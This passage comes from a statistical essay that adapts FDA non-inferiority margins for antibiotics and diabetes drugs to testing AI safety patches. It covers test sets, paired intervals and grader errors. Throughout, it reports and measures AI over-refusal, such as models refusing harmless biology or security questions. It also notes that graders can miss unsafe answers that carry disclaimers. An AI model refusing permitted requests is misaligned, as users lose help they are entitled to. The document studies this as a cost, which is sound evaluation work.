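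The auditors also found that the FDA had become stricter since 2007, and they found no sign that successive approvals had led to steadily weaker drugs. They did not assess whether the FDA was right to accept the margins it did, so their figures show only how often it objected. Margins may have lacked good evidence more often than that. The audit excluded Ketek because the company had applied before the audit period.

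Guidance was part of the problem. Several of the FDA's documents on particular diseases told companies to justify their margins without explaining how.

### Strict margins and the supply of new drugs

The first objection to strict margins is that they require large trials, because halving the margin quadruples the number of patients needed. If both drugs cure 80% of patients, a trial with 80% power needs about 63 patients per group for a 20-point margin, 250 for a 10-point margin and 1,000 for a 5-point margin. Patients with a rare resistant infection may be too few and too ill for the larger trials, and a company that expects to earn little from an antibiotic may decide not to develop it.

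The FDA's change of course angered its critics. *Markey and Grassley as Brutus* (2010), a post about the GAO report on the blog Antibiotics: The Perfect Storm, called the agency's antibiotic policy after Ketek a "nosedive into gagaland" and accused the agency of trying to pacify an influential group of statisticians.

The National Center for Health Research testified to an FDA committee against a proposal to widen margins, which would have let companies run smaller trials. It argued that ten new antibiotics would be no help if regulators later had to withdraw them. It also pointed out that otherwise healthy patients often recover without treatment, so a trial in such patients reveals little about people with resistant infections.

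The two sides were partly arguing about different illnesses. In sinusitis, the objection to non-inferiority trials is that no margin, however strict, is meaningful until someone measures the benefit of treatment. For a deadly infection with a well-established treatment, the shortage of patients is a real obstacle, and a somewhat less effective drug may save people whom the usual one cannot help. As a compromise, the FDA's anti-infective document allowed the agency to approve some drugs that failed to show equivalence but had another important advantage. Their labels would carry a prominent restriction, such as advice not to use the drug first.

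Non-inferiority trials were still the norm for new antibiotics after the rules became stricter, according to research reported by RAPS, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. The researchers concluded that drugs meant to fill unmet needs had reached the market without evidence that they improved patient outcomes. The stricter rules may still have deterred companies from developing some drugs, but a list of approved drugs would not show this.

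### Limits on heart risk for diabetes drugs

Companies usually win approval for a diabetes drug by showing that it lowers blood sugar. In the 2000s, several studies suggested that some of these drugs might also harm the heart. In trials of muraglitazar, 35 of 2,374 patients on the drug died, had a heart attack or had a stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 on placebo or another drug. The risk was about 2.2 times as high, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 4.66. An analysis of 42 trials then linked rosiglitazone, a drug already on sale, to a 43% higher risk of heart attack.

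The FDA consulted an advisory committee in July 2008 and issued *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) that December. The guidance used the ratio of the risk of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death on the new drug to the risk in the control group. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% interval for this ratio was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could sell the drug but would generally have to run another trial to show that it was below 1.3. These were non-inferiority tests for safety, with margins of 80% and 30% above the control group's risk.

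The FDA added that meeting the limit might not be enough. If the estimated risk was 1.5 times that of the control group, an upper confidence limit below 1.8 would not reassure the agency. The confidence interval would then start at about 1.25 or higher, so the trial would have shown that the drug increased the risk.

The limit of 1.3 has a clear source. Most of the committee thought that an upper limit somewhere between 1.2 and 1.4 was reasonable, according to a background paper by the FDA (2018). The FDA's documents do not explain the choice of 1.8, but the number of events needed suggests a reason. For two groups of equal size and a drug that makes no difference to risk, the required number of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths is approximately

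events ≈ 4 × (z₁ + z₂)² / (ln R)²

where R is the limit on the ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. With 90% power, this gives 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and 611 for a limit of 1.3. A trial of semaglutide designed to meet the 1.8 limit planned for at least 122 events. The lower limit needs five times as many, which could delay approval by years. BioCentury's *Diabetes safety test* (2008) described the rule as a middle path between safety advocates, who wanted trials of heart outcomes before approval, and their opponents.

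The rule greatly increased the amount of evidence. Before it, the FDA had 40 events for saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. Even if 38 events had split equally between two groups of the same size, the upper limit would have been about 1.9. The later trials collected 1,222 events for saxagliptin, 1,302 for liraglutide and 621 for alogliptin. The saxagliptin trial enrolled 16,492 people. The liraglutide trial enrolled 9,340 in 32 countries and ran from 2010 to 2016, according to *Evaluation of Consistency of Treatment Response Across Regions*.

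Patients in the saxagliptin trial had about 3.5 events per 100 people a year, so a relative increase of 30% would have meant roughly one more event per 100 people every year. That is a lot for a drug that millions of people might take for decades.

By 2018, eight drugs had completed such trials. None was shown to increase the combined risk, and some lowered it. RAPS reported that the FDA approved empagliflozin and liraglutide for reducing the risk of cardiovascular death in people with type 2 diabetes. The trials also found harms that the limits did not cover. More patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized with heart failure, and more patients on canagliflozin had amputations.

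The FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance in March 2020 and proposed a replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). No trial had found the kind of increased risk the rule was meant to detect, and the agency's advisers wanted further trials only when a particular drug raised concern. The draft recommends at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug in late-stage trials. It also recommends at least 1,500 patients treated for a year, 500 for two years, and minimum numbers of older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease.

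These requirements set how much testing a company must do. It can meet all of them without ruling out a 30% increase in heart risk, although the FDA can still ask it to rule out a meaningful risk if an earlier study raises concern.

Dropping the blanket rule was defensible, because the trials were very large and the early safety concerns had not been confirmed in the newer drugs. But eight clean results are limited evidence for dropping it. Even if the eight drugs were a random sample of new diabetes drugs, the results would be compatible with up to 31% of such drugs being harmful enough to fail. The eight drugs also came from only three classes, so the results were not independent. And companies may have abandoned risky drugs early because they knew a large trial was coming, in which case the rule would have worked even though no drug failed.

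### Whether "not much worse" helps patients

Silvio Garattini and Vittorio Bertele' argued in 2007 that all non-inferiority trials are unethical because they disregard patients' interests. In their view, volunteers accept the risks of an unfamiliar drug in a trial that isn't designed to find out whether it is an improvement.

Prescrire (2024), an independent French publisher of drug reviews, cited their paper in its comments on the European Medicines Agency's plans for a new guideline. Prescrire wanted the agency to require at least two trials showing that a new drug is better than standard care, where such care exists. It would allow non-inferiority trials only in rare cases, and only if robust data already suggested that the drug was less toxic or more convenient.

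The usual reply is that patients can gain in ways a cure rate does not measure. A drug may have fewer side effects, interact with fewer other drugs or cost less. GAO gave the example of Exjade, a daily tablet for people with too much iron in their blood. The alternative was an infusion lasting 8 to 24 hours a day. A second drug can also help patients for whom the first doesn't work. When an older antibiotic cures 95% of patients, a new one can be at most 5 percentage points better, so proving superiority takes a very large trial even for a perfect drug.

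This reply works only if the other advantage is real. Prescrire's condition is reasonable, and the 2025 European draft similarly does not allow a wider margin for an advantage that a company has merely assumed.

Prescrire also wanted a ban on using non-inferiority trials against placebo to show that a drug is not harmful. It argued that this conclusion would be false because all drugs have adverse effects. This is a good reason to avoid the words "not harmful", but it is a weak argument against the trials themselves. The diabetes trials tested whether any added risk was below a stated limit, and they produced some of the best evidence available about these drugs, including evidence of harm. The European agency kept this use of non-inferiority trials in its draft.

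EFPIA, the European drug industry federation, asked for clearer rules and more flexibility in its comments on the *Concept paper for the Development of a Guideline on Non-Inferiority* (2024). It wanted examples of how to justify a margin clinically as well as statistically, especially for outcomes such as weight loss that have no customary margin. It also asked when a single trial would be enough and what companies should do when a non-inferiority trial isn't feasible. It urged the agency to reconsider time-consuming analyses that delay patients' access to drugs.

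EFPIA also wanted the agency to accept feasibility as a legitimate reason for these trials. For example, a company might show that a drug lowers blood sugar and rule out extra heart risk, without trying to show a heart benefit, because that would take longer or need more patients. This is hard to reconcile with Prescrire's position, but several diabetes drugs reached patients this way years before anyone knew that they protected the heart. The request for worked examples is also fair, because regulators had long asked for justified margins without explaining how to produce them.

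### What carries over to over-refusal

A developer could repeat the mistake of 1992 by allowing a wider margin if the test shows a high refusal rate. The developer can avoid this by setting the margin after measuring the old version's refusal rate but before testing the patch.

The FDA kept Ketek's approval for pneumonia but withdrew it for sinusitis, although the drug carried the same risk to the liver whichever infection it treated. Similarly, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests may be worth having for questions about pathogens but not for questions about cooking, and a single margin for all topics would not reflect that difference. However, a patient with pneumonia takes a risk for their own benefit, while a user's harmless request is usually refused to protect other people. That is a reason to be more careful about over-refusal than the size of each individual loss would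 suggest.

A developer could adapt the two diabetes limits to release an urgent patch before a full test. For example, it could require one test before release to show that any rise in over-refusal is less than two points, and another soon afterward to show that it is less than one point. If the patch causes no true rise, the first test needs about a quarter as many harmless prompts as the second. Following the FDA's caution, the developer should also consider the estimated rise, not just its upper confidence limit. If the estimate is 1.5 points and the upper limit is 1.9, the patch meets the two-point margin but has almost certainly made the model less helpful.

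The FDA could legally require the second trial, but a developer that sets its own rule can quietly drop the second test. It would help if the patch expired at a set deadline unless it had passed that test. The deadline has to be much shorter than the roughly six years the liraglutide trial took, because a model may be replaced within months. However, a loose first margin is less dangerous for over-refusal than it was for heart attacks, because a developer can withdraw a bad patch in a day.

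Antibiotic companies had a serious argument that strict margins would make their trials impossible. Developers testing for over-refusal can rarely argue this, because a few thousand more harmless prompts cost little compared with a few hundred more patients. The argument is stronger when a developer loosens a filter, because the test then requires harmful prompts, which are harder to obtain. If the developer can't get enough, it could release the looser filter only to a limited group, such as verified researchers, as the FDA does with restricted labels for drugs.

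## Comparing the old and patched model on fixed test sets

A fixed test set is a list of prompts that a developer runs through both versions of a model, usually before release. It provides the evidence about a patch that is easiest to collect and repeat, and it suits the paired methods described earlier. The meaning of the results for users depends on how the prompts were chosen. People who compile over-refusal sets look for harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, so refusal rates on these sets are usually much higher than in ordinary use.

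### How over-refusal sets are made

Researchers wrote the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest (2023) by hand, and experts checked them. A language model generated the roughly 80,000 prompts in OR-Bench (2024) from lists of toxic words, and several other models checked that they were harmless.

In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used language models to make harder prompts that sounded dangerous but were harmless. One model wrote each prompt using people, places and objects from genuinely harmful prompts, and another judged whether it was actually dangerous. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a separate pool refused to answer it and a final model confirmed that it was harmless. They collected about 16,000 prompts this way, and people checked the 1,100 set aside for testing. The paper also reports one group of models' average refusal rate on each set.

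| Set | Prompts | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 12.1% |
| PHTest | 3,260 | 14.0% |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 | 6.2% |
| FalseReject | 16,000 | 40.5% |

Much of FalseReject's high rate probably comes from including only prompts that some model refused. Selecting prompts this way can mislead developers testing a patch. Suppose the old version refuses a certain kind of prompt 10% of the time, at random, and the developer collects 100 such prompts that it refused. The patched version will refuse about 10 of them even if the patch changed nothing, so over-refusal seems to have fallen from 100% to 10%. Rerunning the old version on the same prompts removes this error. But the set still consists of prompts the old version tended to refuse, so the test could miss a patch that makes the model refuse a new kind of request.

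More recent sets cover other kinds of input. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that accept audio, and one of them, Qwen3-Omni, refused 48.8% of the harmless requests. System prompts that asked for more scrutiny increased refusals in some models, but in others they had little effect or reduced refusals of some kinds of request. The developer therefore has to test both versions with the system prompts that users will get.

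*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes software that removes the words that make a prompt harmful, translates the remaining template and fills the gaps with harmless words. It turned 200 English prompts into 29,598 harmless ones for measuring over-refusal in 60 languages. Safety experts fluent in some of these languages checked a sample from the project and accepted 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They often rejected a "harmless" label because the softened prompt still read as harmful. A patched model that starts refusing prompts from the disputed 35% may therefore be right to do so. The developer can check by asking people to review every prompt that only one version of the model refuses, without telling them which version refused.

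### Comparing rates alone

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* makes a comparison common in over-refusal research. The researchers added a training stage that teaches a model to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones that resemble them, then tested the model on five over-refusal sets of 250 to 3,269 prompts each and on 938 harmful prompts. Llama 3 8B answered 85% of OR-Bench prompts, up from 59% with standard safety training, and gave safe responses to 91% of the harmful prompts, down from 93%. The researchers call the safety "comparable".

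The results table gives rates without intervals. If the safety figures came from a single pool of 938 prompts and the two models' results were treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the change in safety would run from a 0.4-point gain to a 4.5-point loss. A paired interval would probably be narrower, but computing it requires the outcome for each prompt. Without a margin, readers also can't tell whether a loss of two or four points still counts as "comparable". *Refuse without Refusal* also uses "comparable" in its abstract to describe the safety of its own method.

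Another problem, which the paper acknowledges, is that the new training stage used all 250 harmless XSTest prompts. On the smallest model, the share of prompts answered rose from 73% to 98% on XSTest but only from 72% to 83% on OR-Bench. The OR-Bench result is the better guide to how the method works on prompts not used in training.

### Singh's audit of equivalence claims

The most detailed study of such comparisons is about model compression, not safety patches. Singh collected public records of how original and compressed models performed on individual test questions. The records yielded 1,707 comparisons, each between two models on one task. The models ranged from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters.

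The median share of questions that changed between right and wrong was 12%, about five times the median change in score of 2.2 percentage points, because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme of these, the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others on a set of 198 questions, so about a third of the results changed.

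Singh also applied a two-point margin to every comparison. About 7% showed equivalence, 23% showed a significant difference, and 71% showed neither. Eleven comparisons showed both, because the difference was real but small. In some other records, the original and compressed models had answered different questions, so no paired comparison was possible, and a reader could not tell this from the scores alone. Singh included a question only if the full prompt text was identical for both models, which is a sensible check for safety patches too.

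The audit started with 17 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, taken from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. One did not meet Singh's criteria, which left the 16 mentioned earlier. None of these declared a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a measured result rather than a margin. None of the sources released item-by-item results for the tasks behind its claim, though three released them for other tasks.

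Singh doesn't call any of the claims false. Five sources reported too little for a numerical assessment or used an unsuitable kind of score. Of the other 11, ten used enough questions for a two-point margin by Singh's calculation, and one was borderline. That count is probably too favourable, because Singh's planning formula underestimates how many questions are needed, as explained earlier. Still, it suggests the main fault was the missing margins and data, and that most of these tests were not far too small.

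The number of claims the audit found to have too few questions also depended heavily on the margin. Singh first used a margin of two points for every claim and found one. Singh then used each source's largest reported difference as its margin and found five, but excluded one claim and published a count of four. Ten days later, Singh returned to two points for every claim, because a reported difference is a measured result and not a margin, and the count returned to one.

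Singh proposes a reporting standard of five lines:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report the share of items that changed beside the net change.
4. Compare the sample size with the size required.
5. Release the result for each item.

A safety patch needs the same five things, with a non-inferiority test in the second line. The factor of five may not apply, though. Compression isn't meant to change the model's answers, so the changes it causes tend to go in both directions. A safety patch pushes the model towards refusal, and if it only adds a filter, there are no new answers to offset the new refusals. The third line matters most for patches that involve further training, which can both add and remove refusals.

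For the fourth line, the developer has to measure how often the two versions differ on each kind of prompt. In Singh's data, a two-point margin required 2,164 questions on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 749 on GPQA, a much harder test, because compression changed fewer results on GPQA. A safety patch probably changes results more often on borderline prompts than on everyday ones, so a borderline set will need more prompts to meet the same margin.

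The fifth line is harder to follow for harmful prompts because the answers can be dangerous. Developers can keep the answers private and publish an identifier and a label for each prompt, which is enough to rerun the paired test.

Singh compared two compression methods on eight combinations of model and test, using five random samples of calibration text for each. In five of the eight combinations, the better method depended on the sample. (In a smaller study, changing only how software extracted the answers raised one model's mathematics score from 23% to 57%.) Rankings of candidate patches could also depend on chance, so if two patches score about the same, developers could retrain each with a different random seed to see whether the ranking holds.

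### A margin for harm

*SafeStart* declares a margin for harm and tests against it. It illustrates the statistics, but the change it evaluates is a way of running models faster, not a safety patch. Some large models send each piece of text through a few of their subnetworks, and operators can save time by using even fewer. The researchers found that this made some models answer harmful requests more often, and they devised a fix that keeps most of the speed. They then had to show that the fixed system was not much more harmful than the original model.

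They set a margin of 3 percentage points. The system passes if the upper end of a 90% Tango interval for the rise in harmful answers is below that margin, which limits the risk of false acceptance to 5%. After freezing all the settings, they assembled 889 harmful requests that they had not used in designing the fix. They fixed the analysis on 28 October 2026, before generating any answers.

| Model | Rise without the fix | Rise with the fix | Shown to be within 3 points? |
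|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 21.4 points | 0.6 points | Yes |
| OLMoE | 10.3 points | 0.8 points | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.8 points | 2.6 points | No |

The rise for DeepSeek-V2-Lite was below the margin, but its interval extended beyond it, so the result is inconclusive. Test size also matters. In a separate experiment with 448 requests and a different time-saving method, the patched OLMoE's rate of harmful answers was 1.1 percentage points higher than the original's, yet it still failed the same three-point criterion.

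The researchers also measured how much the results vary when the model has not changed. They reran seven original models four times in each of three prompt formats, with the 472 prompts in a different order, for a total of 84 comparisons. The harm rate changed by up to 2.75 points, almost the whole margin. For another model, all four reruns came out lower than the first run, one of them by 3.6 points. Anyone comparing a patched version of that model with only the first run would have credited the patch with a drop that happened without it.

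The paired interval already allows for most of this noise. Of the 84 comparisons, four showed a significant difference at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about four. But noise widens the interval, which makes the test harder to pass. The developer can reduce the noise by running both versions several times and averaging the results for each prompt.

The 3-point margin may have been influenced by early results, since the researchers disclose that they chose it after running the first two models. The plan for the 889 requests was made before any of those answers existed, but it used the same margin. The margin also suits only models with a high harm rate. In the main tests, which used requests worded to get past refusals, the three original models gave harmful answers 24–47% of the time, so 3 more points is a modest increase.

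### A gate on raw counts

Khan and colleagues at Intel built a gate that compared observed rates with no margin for harm, so it rejected a revision because 1 of 89 is slightly more than 1 of 90. They fixed this by comparing only the prompts that both versions had answered, as a paired test already does, but the gate was still very sensitive to chance.

Suppose that on each run 1% of 90 prompts change from safe to unsafe by chance, and another 1% change the other way. The gate would then reject about a third of revisions that have no effect on harm and accept about 40% of revisions that raise the harm rate by one percentage point. Adding a margin would not fix this with only 90 prompts, because even if no answer changed, a 95% Tango interval would extend about 4 percentage points above zero.

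The gate allowed over-refusal to rise by two points, but the set used for these decisions had only about 30 harmless prompts, so a single new refusal raised the rate by 3.3 points. A revision could therefore add a refusal only if it also fixed an old one. Converting a margin into a number of prompts when setting it shows whether the test set is large enough for the margin to matter.

### Prompts that every version answers

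*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 5,914 harmless prompts from public over-refusal sets and found the older sets "close to saturated", meaning that the models answered nearly everything. Prompts that no version of a model would refuse can't reveal over-refusal, even though the refusal rate on these older sets has plenty of room to rise.

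Suppose a filter gives every request a danger score from 0 to 1 and blocks those above 0.9, and a patch lowers the threshold to 0.7. If every prompt in the test set scores below 0.3, both versions answer all of them. The measured rise in blocked requests is then zero, with a narrow interval if the set is large. But the patched filter now blocks harmless requests that score 0.8. Adding more prompts that score below 0.3 would narrow the interval further without revealing these new blocks.

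Khan and colleagues found something like this when they tested Claude Haiku 4.5. The model refused none of the XSTest prompts, with or without the added safety instructions. On harmless tasks that involved using software tools, its refusal rate was 78% without the instructions and 89% with the first version of them. The size of this rise, which XSTest did not show, is very uncertain because there were only 12 of these tasks, each run three times.

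Prompts that the old version always refuses are equally useless for detecting new refusals. The most informative prompts are those that the old version answers but a slightly more cautious version would refuse. The developer can find some by making a deliberately overcautious version and sampling the harmless prompts that it refuses but the old version answers. The developer has to run the old version again on these prompts, for the reason given above. The test set also has to include some prompts from topics that the patch was not meant to affect.

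### Prompts that are variants of one another

Templates make large test sets easy to build, but results for prompts from the same template tend to change together. Neuwinger and colleagues made up to 15 harmful variants of each original prompt in each language, as well as the harmless ones. In one of Khan and colleagues' tests, 40 prompts came from eight requests, each presented in five ways.

A clustered interval treats each original request as the unit. Let Sⱼ be the number of new refusals minus the number of new answers among the variants of request j, kⱼ the number of variants, d the overall rise and n the total number of prompts. The standard error is approximately

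√(Σ (Sⱼ − kⱼd)²) / n

where the sum runs over the original requests. Take the earlier example of 2,000 prompts with 30 new refusals and 18 new answers, and suppose they are 200 requests in ten wordings each. If the 30 new refusals come from five requests, with six wordings affected in each, and the 18 new answers come from three requests in the same way, the standard error rises from 0.35 points to 0.85. The 95% interval for the rise in over-refusal then runs from about −1.1 to 2.3 points instead of −0.1 to 1.28, and the patch fails even with a two-point margin. With only eight requests changing, the interval is itself only a rough guide.

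More wordings help less and less. If ρ is the correlation between changes to variants of the same request, and each request has k variants, the n prompts are worth about

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Neuwinger and colleagues' 29,598 harmless prompts come from 200 originals, or about 148 each. With a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about 1,900 independent prompts, and no number of further variants could bring the total above 2,000. New requests would add much more information than new wordings of old ones. The variants are still valuable for finding out whether the patch affects some languages more than others.

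Near-duplicates can also appear in sets that were not built from templates, especially when a developer merges several public collections. *SafeStart* used software to compare the wording of requests and dropped those that closely matched another request in the held-out set or one in its earlier tests. This method will not catch two requests that mean the same thing in different words, so it is safer to group prompts by topic or source as well.

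### From borderline prompts to ordinary use

Even a precise result on borderline prompts is a poor guide to how often users will be refused unnecessarily, because that also depends on how common such prompts are. Suppose a patch raises the refusal rate on borderline prompts by 10 points, and these prompts make up 0.5% of harmless traffic. If nothing else changes, the overall refusal rate on harmless traffic rises by 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 points, or five extra refusals per 10,000 requests.

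In general, the developer divides traffic into types of request, measures the rise on each and weights it by that type's share of traffic:

overall rise = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …

where w is the share and δ the rise. This also shows where the uncertainty lies. Say the developer tests 1,000 borderline prompts and finds a rise of 10 points, with an interval from 8 to 12. Those prompts contribute between 0.04 and 0.06 points to the overall rise. The developer also tests 1,000 ordinary prompts, and none of them changes. The Tango interval for these still extends to 0.38 points, and since they represent 99.5% of traffic, they could add nearly that much to the total. Almost all the uncertainty therefore comes from the ordinary prompts, where nothing happened. To bring their possible contribution down to 0.05 points, the developer would need about 7,600 of them. A set of borderline prompts alone, however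 large, can't show that a patch meets an overall margin.

The weights are also uncertain, and they differ between users. If 20% of a security researcher's requests are borderline, the same patch raises that person's refusal rate by at least 2 points. The developer should therefore report the unweighted result for borderline prompts beside the overall estimate, along with separate estimates for groups of users whose work involves many such requests.

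Reweighting by past traffic makes much less sense when measuring harm. An attacker can choose whichever request works and send it repeatedly, so the frequency of similar requests in past traffic is a poor measure of the danger.

### What developers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both discuss refusals when they release models. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, a document describing the model and its safety tests, Anthropic describes the model's over-refusal as "very low" on topics covered by its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says the new filters flag fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. It says it chose a "wider safety margin" because of the model's greater hacking ability, and that the filters will still block some harmless uses. This margin is extra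 caution in the filter and tends to increase over-refusal, unlike a non-inferiority margin, which limits it.

A ranking of filters can show whether over-refusal has risen or fallen, but it can't establish non-inferiority. For that, Anthropic would have to report how many harmless requests it tested, how many each filter flagged, the interval for the difference, and the rise it was prepared to accept.

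OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even 100 requests would have been enough to detect an improvement that large. These figures don't measure how many harmless security requests Astra refuses. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A test with an ordinary account would miss any over-refusal this causes, so the developer has to run the harmless prompts with both ordinary and flagged accounts.

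Outside testers have found much higher rates on some kinds of question. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model on roughly 8% of the tasks in its collection of ten tests, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These results don't contradict Anthropic's "very low" figure, which concerned different topics. They also don't estimate what a typical user would experience, because the tests contain far more science than most people's conversations. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Developers could do the same for a patch to show how much of the patched model's apparent helpfulness depends on the fallback.

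## Errors in automated grading of refusals and harm

A test with thousands of prompts produces more answers than people can read, so developers usually have another language model, the grader, label whether each answer is a refusal or whether it is harmful. The statistical tests and intervals described so far apply to the grader's labels instead of the true outcomes. The grader's mistakes can let a damaging patch pass, and adding prompts does not correct them.

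For over-refusal, a grader's sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals, and its specificity is the share of real answers that it labels as answers. Because refusals of harmless requests are rare, even a grader that scores high on both can produce many false flags. If a model refuses 60 of 2,000 harmless prompts, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity will find about 54 of the refusals and wrongly flag about 39 of the 1,940 answers, so roughly four in ten of its flags are false.

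Real graders vary widely in accuracy. Glass and Miron (2026), in *CompOrca*, compared published refusal detectors with human labels on 450 responses from a large training dataset. Lists of stock phrases, like the one Xue and colleagues used, caught at most about 5% of the responses that withheld what the user wanted. WildGuard, a moderation model, caught 94%. The dataset is hard for phrase lists because many of its non-answers say that a question has no answer. On harmful requests, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports close agreement between a grader and a human who labelled 185 responses without seeing the grader's labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.91 for refusals and 0.86 for unsafe answers. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that harm graders often did little better than chance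 on responses to deliberate attacks. Its sample included only responses that another grader had flagged as harmful.

### The same errors on both versions

Let p be a version's true refusal rate, Se the grader's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The observed refusal rate is

Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

If Se and Sp are the same for both versions, subtracting the old version's observed rate from the patched version's leaves

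observed rise = (Se + Sp − 1) × δ

If the grader has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the measured change in a rate is 0.88 times the true change. A true rise of 1.1 points is then measured as about 0.97 points, which falls within a one-point margin. The effective margin is 1.14 points.

The errors also add noise. If the grader's mistakes on the two versions are independent, the discordance rate in the running example rises from 2.4% to about 6.2%, and the standard error from 0.35 points to 0.56. In a small test, this noise masks much of the bias. A patch with a true rise of exactly one point should pass 2.5% of the time, but with this grader it passes about 4% of the time with 2,000 prompts and 7.5% with 11,800. The developer can remove the bias by lowering the margin to 0.88 points, but the test then needs about 6,300 prompts instead of 1,900 for 80% power when the patch has no effect.

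In a superiority test, the same shrinkage makes the test harder to pass. A true 5-point drop in harmful answers is measured as 4.4 points, so an inaccurate grader may cause the test to miss a real improvement but is unlikely to produce a false one. The shrinkage becomes dangerous again when a developer loosens a filter, because the grader then understates the rise in harm.

Grading errors affect relative margins much more than absolute ones. Grint, White and colleagues (2026), in *Imprecision in tuberculosis infection outcomes*, simulated vaccine trials with a margin that allowed the new vaccine up to a 25% higher infection risk. They set its true risk exactly 25% higher, so it should have passed 2.5% of the time. With an infection test of 95% sensitivity and specificity, it passed in 28% of trials when the control group's true risk was 8%, and in 97% when the risk was 2%. False positives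 add nearly the same amount to both groups' measured risk, which mostly cancels in a subtraction but not in a ratio. Imperfect sensitivity alone had almost no effect.

Grading errors make a relative margin unreliable for rare harms, where it would otherwise make sense. If a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity will flag about 2.1% of answers. If a patch triples the true rate, the flagged rate rises by only about 8%. People therefore need to check every flagged answer, which is feasible when the grader flags so few.

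### When refusals become softer

A safety patch can easily change the style of a model's refusals. Suppose the patched model replaces "I can't help" with general advice that omits what the user asked for, and the grader's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% while its specificity stays at 98%.

| | True refusal rate | Observed refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3% | 0.9 × 3 + 0.02 × 97 = 4.6% |
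| Patched version | 5% | 0.7 × 5 + 0.02 × 95 = 5.4% |

A true 2-point rise in over-refusal appears as a rise of about 0.8 points, so a large enough test will nearly always accept the patch at a one-point margin. If the grader's sensitivity fell below about 55%, the patch would appear to reduce over-refusal.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives a general formula. With 0 for the old version and 1 for the patched one, it becomes

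observed rise = (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1) × δ + (Se₁ − Se₀) × p₁ − (Sp₁ − Sp₀) × (1 − p₁)

In one of Schultzberg's examples, a true 2-point improvement in quality appears as a 0.25-point decline because the grader's sensitivity to good answers is 3 points lower for the new version.

On harmless prompts, 1 − p₁ is close to 1, so even a small change in the grader's specificity matters. If the patched model starts adding warnings to its answers and specificity falls from 98% to 97%, the apparent rise in refusals grows by almost one point. Changes in grader accuracy can also distort the harm test. If a patch only adds disclaimers to unsafe answers, and the grader's sensitivity to those answers falls from 90% to 60%, an unchanged harm rate of 12% appears to drop by 3.6 points.

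Some direct evidence shows that a grader's overall accuracy can hide differences in its error rates between conditions. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented cities, films and scientists, then tried different follow-up prompts. An automatic grader checked the responses for unsupported claims and agreed with reference labels on 92% of 288 responses. Yet its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one kind of prompt to 33.3% under another. On 300 matched cases, the difference between two follow-ups was 9.3 points according to the grader but 2.3 points according to the reference labels. The reference labels came from another language model, and each false-positive rate is based on at most 38 responses, so these rates are very uncertain.

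*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model graders overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because grader and model often make the same mistakes. A patch that sends requests to a weaker fallback model could therefore look more helpful than it is.

### Partial answers

OpenAI has trained models to give answers between compliance and refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe three ways for a model to respond: a direct answer, a refusal that suggests alternatives, and a "safe completion", which gives general guidance without the dangerous details. In one example, a user asks what current and wire length will ignite a material used in fireworks. GPT-5 withholds the numbers but points to safety standards and offers to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier. Someone running a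 licensed display would get some help from this response but not the numbers they asked for, so neither "refused" nor "complied" describes it well.

Researchers put such answers on different sides of the line. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) counts partial refusals as over-refusal, while *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) counts only explicit refusals. *UpSafe°C* (2025), which tests a safety method on difficult but harmless prompts from OR-Bench, reports the categories separately:

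| | Full answer | Partial refusal | Full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.6% | 2.2% | 26.2% |
| With the safety method | 60.2% | 9.7% | 30.1% |

Over-refusal rises by 3.9 points if only full refusals count and by 11.4 points if partial refusals count too. The developer therefore has to specify the definition of refusal along with the margin.

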